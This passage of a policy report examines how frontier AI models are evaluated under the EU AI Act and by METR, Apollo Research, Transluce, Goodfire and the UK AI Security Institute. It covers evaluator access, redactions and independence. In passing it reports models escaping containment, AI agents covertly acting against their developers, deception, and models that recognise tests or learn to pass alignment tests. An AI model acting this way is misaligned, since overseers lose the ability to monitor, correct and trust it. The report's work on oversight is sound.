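The Commission's control over what its experts disclose is less worrying than a developer's veto, because the Commission can fine a company or restrict its model. But the Commission did not follow up its own research centre's suspicious findings on diesel emissions. If it likewise ignored a finding about an AI model, the experts who made the finding could not freely warn anyone else.

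Uuk proposed that the Commission publish a summary of each evaluation with legitimate trade secrets removed. Outsiders would learn from it that the Commission knew of a fault, and could ask what it had done about it. The summary would not have to explain how to carry out an attack.

### Evaluators that developers hire

The developer of a model with systemic risk must also run its own evaluations of the model. It can sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that it does this properly. The Code calls for independent outside evaluators, with two main exceptions: when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, and when the developer has searched for qualified evaluators but failed to appoint any. The second exception could matter a lot while so few evaluators exist.

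The developer chooses the evaluator and normally pays it. The Code requires adequate access, but the contract between developer and evaluator determines most of the details, as it does when developers invite in nonprofits without being legally required to.

The AI Office is trying to limit developers' freedom to choose their evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, describes a planned system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, which experts from 19 organisations discussed in July. An evaluator should understand the hazard as well as the model, and be free of the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) kept these requirements separate from those for experts under Article 92,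 so a good score would not automatically qualify an institute to serve as an Article 92 expert as well.

Financial independence is difficult to score when the developer pays the fee. If the AI Office compares the fee with an organisation's total income, large institutes will score well, even where one developer's contract pays for much of a small AI department like LNE's. A useful score would also compare the fee with the department's income.

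Evaluators' right to publish is also unsettled. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, from November 2026, invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluation, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a developer for an extended period. The AI Office wants to discuss what these evaluators may publish, when a developer may delay a report or black out parts of it, and whether omissions should be noted in the report. It also asks who should grade the evaluators.

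### What has happened since August

The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel helped write the Commission's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models escaped containment. The companies had to list every such incident, state whether it affected the EU, and explain what they had changed. Their answers could lead to an evaluation under Article 92, but there is no public sign that the Commission has started one or appointed an expert to conduct one.

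Some campaigners want the Commission to move faster. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged EU leaders in November to support evaluations and, where necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market. They argued that the Act's most demanding obligations still depend on what developers say about themselves. To fix this, the Commission needs both legal powers and someone to run the tests.

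No applied research institute appears to have taken on any of the four roles. Members of the scientific panel serve in a personal capacity, so an institute would have no part in the work even if the Commission appointed one of its researchers. The AI Office has also assembled a network of evaluators that, according to the European Commission, includes research institutions, companies and public bodies. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* that the network's members reviewed outside evaluations of AI models in 2025 to help the Commission prepare the implementing rules. Reviewing other people's tests is a good way to learn and is close to the second-team role that would suit a measurement institute, but an institute can do it without having attacked a frontier model itself. Experience of such attacks is what the Commission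 will need most when it first uses Article 92.

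## The nonprofits and the UK institute that test frontier models now

Most people who know how to attack a frontier model work for the developers, a few nonprofits or Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The nonprofits and AISI have tested these models for several years, often before release, and in October 2026 one nonprofit began working inside a developer's offices. A government that wants an applied research institute to evaluate frontier models has to ask what the institute would add to the work of the nonprofits and AISI.

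### METR's team at Anthropic

*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from the Californian nonprofit METR, examined the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR unusual access, letting it use the company's most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers.

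Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team now had "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff have company equipment and desks and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive details but cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

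Evaluators with this kind of access can watch a model during training, question employees and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. They can also study how models behave in the company's everyday work, which helps when a model can tell that it is being tested.

### Three assessments of automated research

If AI took over the research that produces better AI, developers might build dangerous models faster than anyone could check them. METR published three assessments of this risk at Anthropic in 2026, which illustrate both the benefits and the drawbacks of deeper access.

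The first concerned a February report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. After reading the report and some non-public material, METR (2026) concluded in May that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. The survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people judge such things poorly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it.

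The missing answer matters more than it may seem. Suppose, in an example with invented numbers, that a company asks 20 randomly chosen employees whether the model could replace a junior researcher.

| Answers | Highest share of all staff who might say yes, at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 no | 14% |
| 19 no, 1 yes | 22% |

If the twentieth person left the question blank, nobody knows which row applies. Even if every respondent answered "no," one employee in seven could still disagree. Employees' opinions are also only indirect evidence of what a model can do.

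METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and other evidence since the model's release supported that conclusion. Anthropic planned to revise its report, so METR wrote a second review that accounted for the expected changes. It published both reviews, explained the differences, and told readers to rely on the original. Readers can therefore see how the company's changes affected METR's opinion, but Fraunhofer's report on the patient record does not show what changed after gematik saw the draft.

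METR published the other two assessments on 5 November. Anthropic supplied a private version of its August risk report and extensive internal data for both. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The last assessment examined how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research in October. It caused concern in the field about how close companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

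METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but not most of the reasons for them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, since publishing how to accelerate AI research could itself increase the danger. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on a question where experts could easily disagree.

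In the four-company exercise, by contrast, METR reported that it had left out nothing else important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it identified in the text. Deeper access in the autumn gave METR better evidence, but the public saw less of it. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than a veto because readers at least know what is missing.

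### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 that OpenAI too would give independent evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes agreements covering four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of each task.

| Assessor | What it examines | Time and access |
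|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; selected unreleased models and training records |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Versions of the model saved during the run, and monitoring records; METR sets its own priorities within the run |
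| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, at least one of them internal only |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers who analyse models' internal workings |

The agreements are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a safety complaint would probably hesitate to contact Apollo under that rule. OpenAI replied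 that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

The terms on publication have improved, though. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, OpenAI (2025) published extracts from its earlier contracts, which required assessors to get its written approval before publishing anything. Under the new agreements, OpenAI can ask for redactions and delays but, according to Apollo, may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its own limits "meta-transparency".

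Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a large gap, because outsiders know least about those models. But Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's managers cannot keep a bad result from everyone above them.

Goodfire fits the definition of an independent evaluator least well. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models, although Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The work may still make models safer, but a government should not count it as independent evaluation.

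The pilots are also short. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by researchers at the think tank GovAI and their co-authors, recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Transluce's pilot will last less than one quarter, though Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in 2027.

### The AI Security Institute

AISI is a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so, unlike INESIA, it can hire staff and make agreements through its department. But it is not a regulator, and no British law requires a developer to give it a model. Developers cooperate voluntarily, and Anthropic and OpenAI have listed AISI's findings in their safety reports.

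The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of computing equipment. It has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000 a year, including an allowance for technical skills. That is close to the federal pay cap that makes hiring hard for CAISI, so high pay alone cannot explain AISI's larger staff. Its bigger budget and the promise of long-term funding probably matter more.

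Computing power affects an evaluation's results as well as its speed. In July 2026 AISI warned that low-budget tests can understate what a model could do in a cyberattack, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). If a model succeeds at a hacking task in 2 percent of attempts, an evaluator who runs only one attempt will almost certainly see it fail. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64 percent. An attacker needs only one success, so an institute with a small budget could report in good faith that a model cannot do something that a well-funded attacker would soon get it to do.

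AISI's place in government gives it influence but limits its independence. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and formerly head of a governance team at OpenAI, also became the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2026 the government made Leung AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to its AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). A warning from AISI can therefore reach the prime minister quickly. But the government also wants AI companies to invest in Britain and could discourage an embarrassing report.

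Parliament has less contact with AISI. In September 2026 the chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director that a meeting request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, writes that AISI is in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. If Parliament gave AISI the power to demand models, AISI would no longer depend on developers' goodwill, but developers might volunteer less than they do now. The European Commission already has such a power but has not yet shown whether legal demands produce as much useful information as a good relationship with developers.

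### How applied research institutes compare

| | Applied research institutes | METR | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist staff | Six technical evaluators at South Korea's institute | Six people at Anthropic alone | More than 100 technical staff |
| Pay | State limits at LNE, Fraunhofer and NIST | No public-sector limit | Up to about £145,000 advertised |
| Computing power | Five GPU servers at South Korea's institute | Largely supplied by developers | Priority access to over £1.5bn of equipment |
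| Speed | About three months for Fraunhofer's patient record review | First high-access report three weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement | First results on Kimi K3 a week after release, with CAISI |
| Money | State funding, grants and clients | Mainly donations | £66m a year from the state |
| Publication | Often needs the client's or developer's consent | Own conclusions, with redactions | Part of a government department |

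Staffing is the hardest part of this gap to close. A ministry can buy servers within a year, but few people have broken the safeguards of several frontier models, and those who have learn much of their skill through access that the institutes don't have. METR has as many people inside one company as South Korea's institute has to test all the models it examines.

Speed is harder to compare because the tasks differ so much, but an institute that negotiates each contract from scratch would struggle to produce anything useful in the weeks before a release. AISI and METR can reuse their existing agreements and test software.

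Applied research institutes have advantages that the table leaves out. They have laboratories and long experience checking whether measurements are repeatable, and most would survive losing any one developer's cooperation. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has argued that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reports.

### Money, friendships and permission

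METR's access at Anthropic depends on Anthropic's consent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison because Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. The objection is legally correct. Expelling METR after an unfavorable report would somewhat embarrass Anthropic, but Anthropic could also narrow METR's access gradually, which fewer people would notice.

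Gyges also thinks METR is too small for the task and too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to decline an audit. METR's reviews of Anthropic are strict enough to suggest that these ties have not stopped it from criticising the company so far. But BRE's fire testers became lenient after years of working with the same few companies, and embedding evaluators in a developer's office makes such familiarity more likely. Rotating the teams would help, though some knowledge would be lost.

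Staff also move between the evaluators and the companies. AISI's scientific leaders include people who led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and some of its junior staff may hope to join the companies. OpenAI's new rules for assessors include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

Evaluators can also depend financially on AI companies or donors. METR has declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth a lot when tests need many attempts. Uuk criticised the EU's draft rules for experts because the rules covered contracts but not ties of this kind. Most of METR's money comes from donors, and a single philanthropic programme, the Audacious Project, gave it about $17 million in 2024. Losing one large donor could force METR to cut much of its staff, whereas LNE has about 5,000 clients and a state subsidy.

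Anthropic's other large evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, depends on Anthropic more directly. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, about 20 times CAISI's basic budget. Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, although, to its credit, it admits that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). But the arrangement has the same basic fault as the audits in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their auditors.

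Accreditation would be of limited help at present. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A model may do well on an alignment test because its training taught it to do well on such tests. Cotra therefore thinks it is too early to talk of "auditing" safety. Evaluators can at least disclose how they worked. Transluce plans to do so using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for an evaluation.

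### Joint tests

The institutes already work with AISI in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that also includes INESIA and South Korea's institute. The network took this name in December 2025. Its ten-language study, in which LNE took part, is a good example of what the institutes can contribute.

Singapore led the study. The participants tested two open models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts, covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. Both people and language models graded the answers. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the automatic graders were not equally reliable in all of them. A team working only in English would have missed both problems. No developer had to grant access, since anyone could download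 the models.

In a later exercise on AI agents, Singapore led the tests for data leaks and fraud, and Britain led the tests for cyberattacks. The participants focused on how to run such tests, which was sensible because two laboratories can get different scores from the same agent if one gives it more attempts or different tools.

Closed models are harder to test jointly because a developer may trust AISI or METR but not a dozen other organisations. The institutes could still help without access to the model. They could write test questions in their own languages, have chemists or engineers check whether a model's dangerous answers would work, and regrade a sample of saved answers. Before testing began, AISI and METR would have to negotiate the developer's permission to share those answers.

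An institute could also read the evidence a developer has redacted. When TNO assessed the Dutch transport card, Royal Holloway read TNO's confidential report and then told the public where it disagreed. A measurement institute with no ties to Anthropic could review METR's evidence on automated research under the same confidentiality rules and say publicly whether it supports METR's conclusions.
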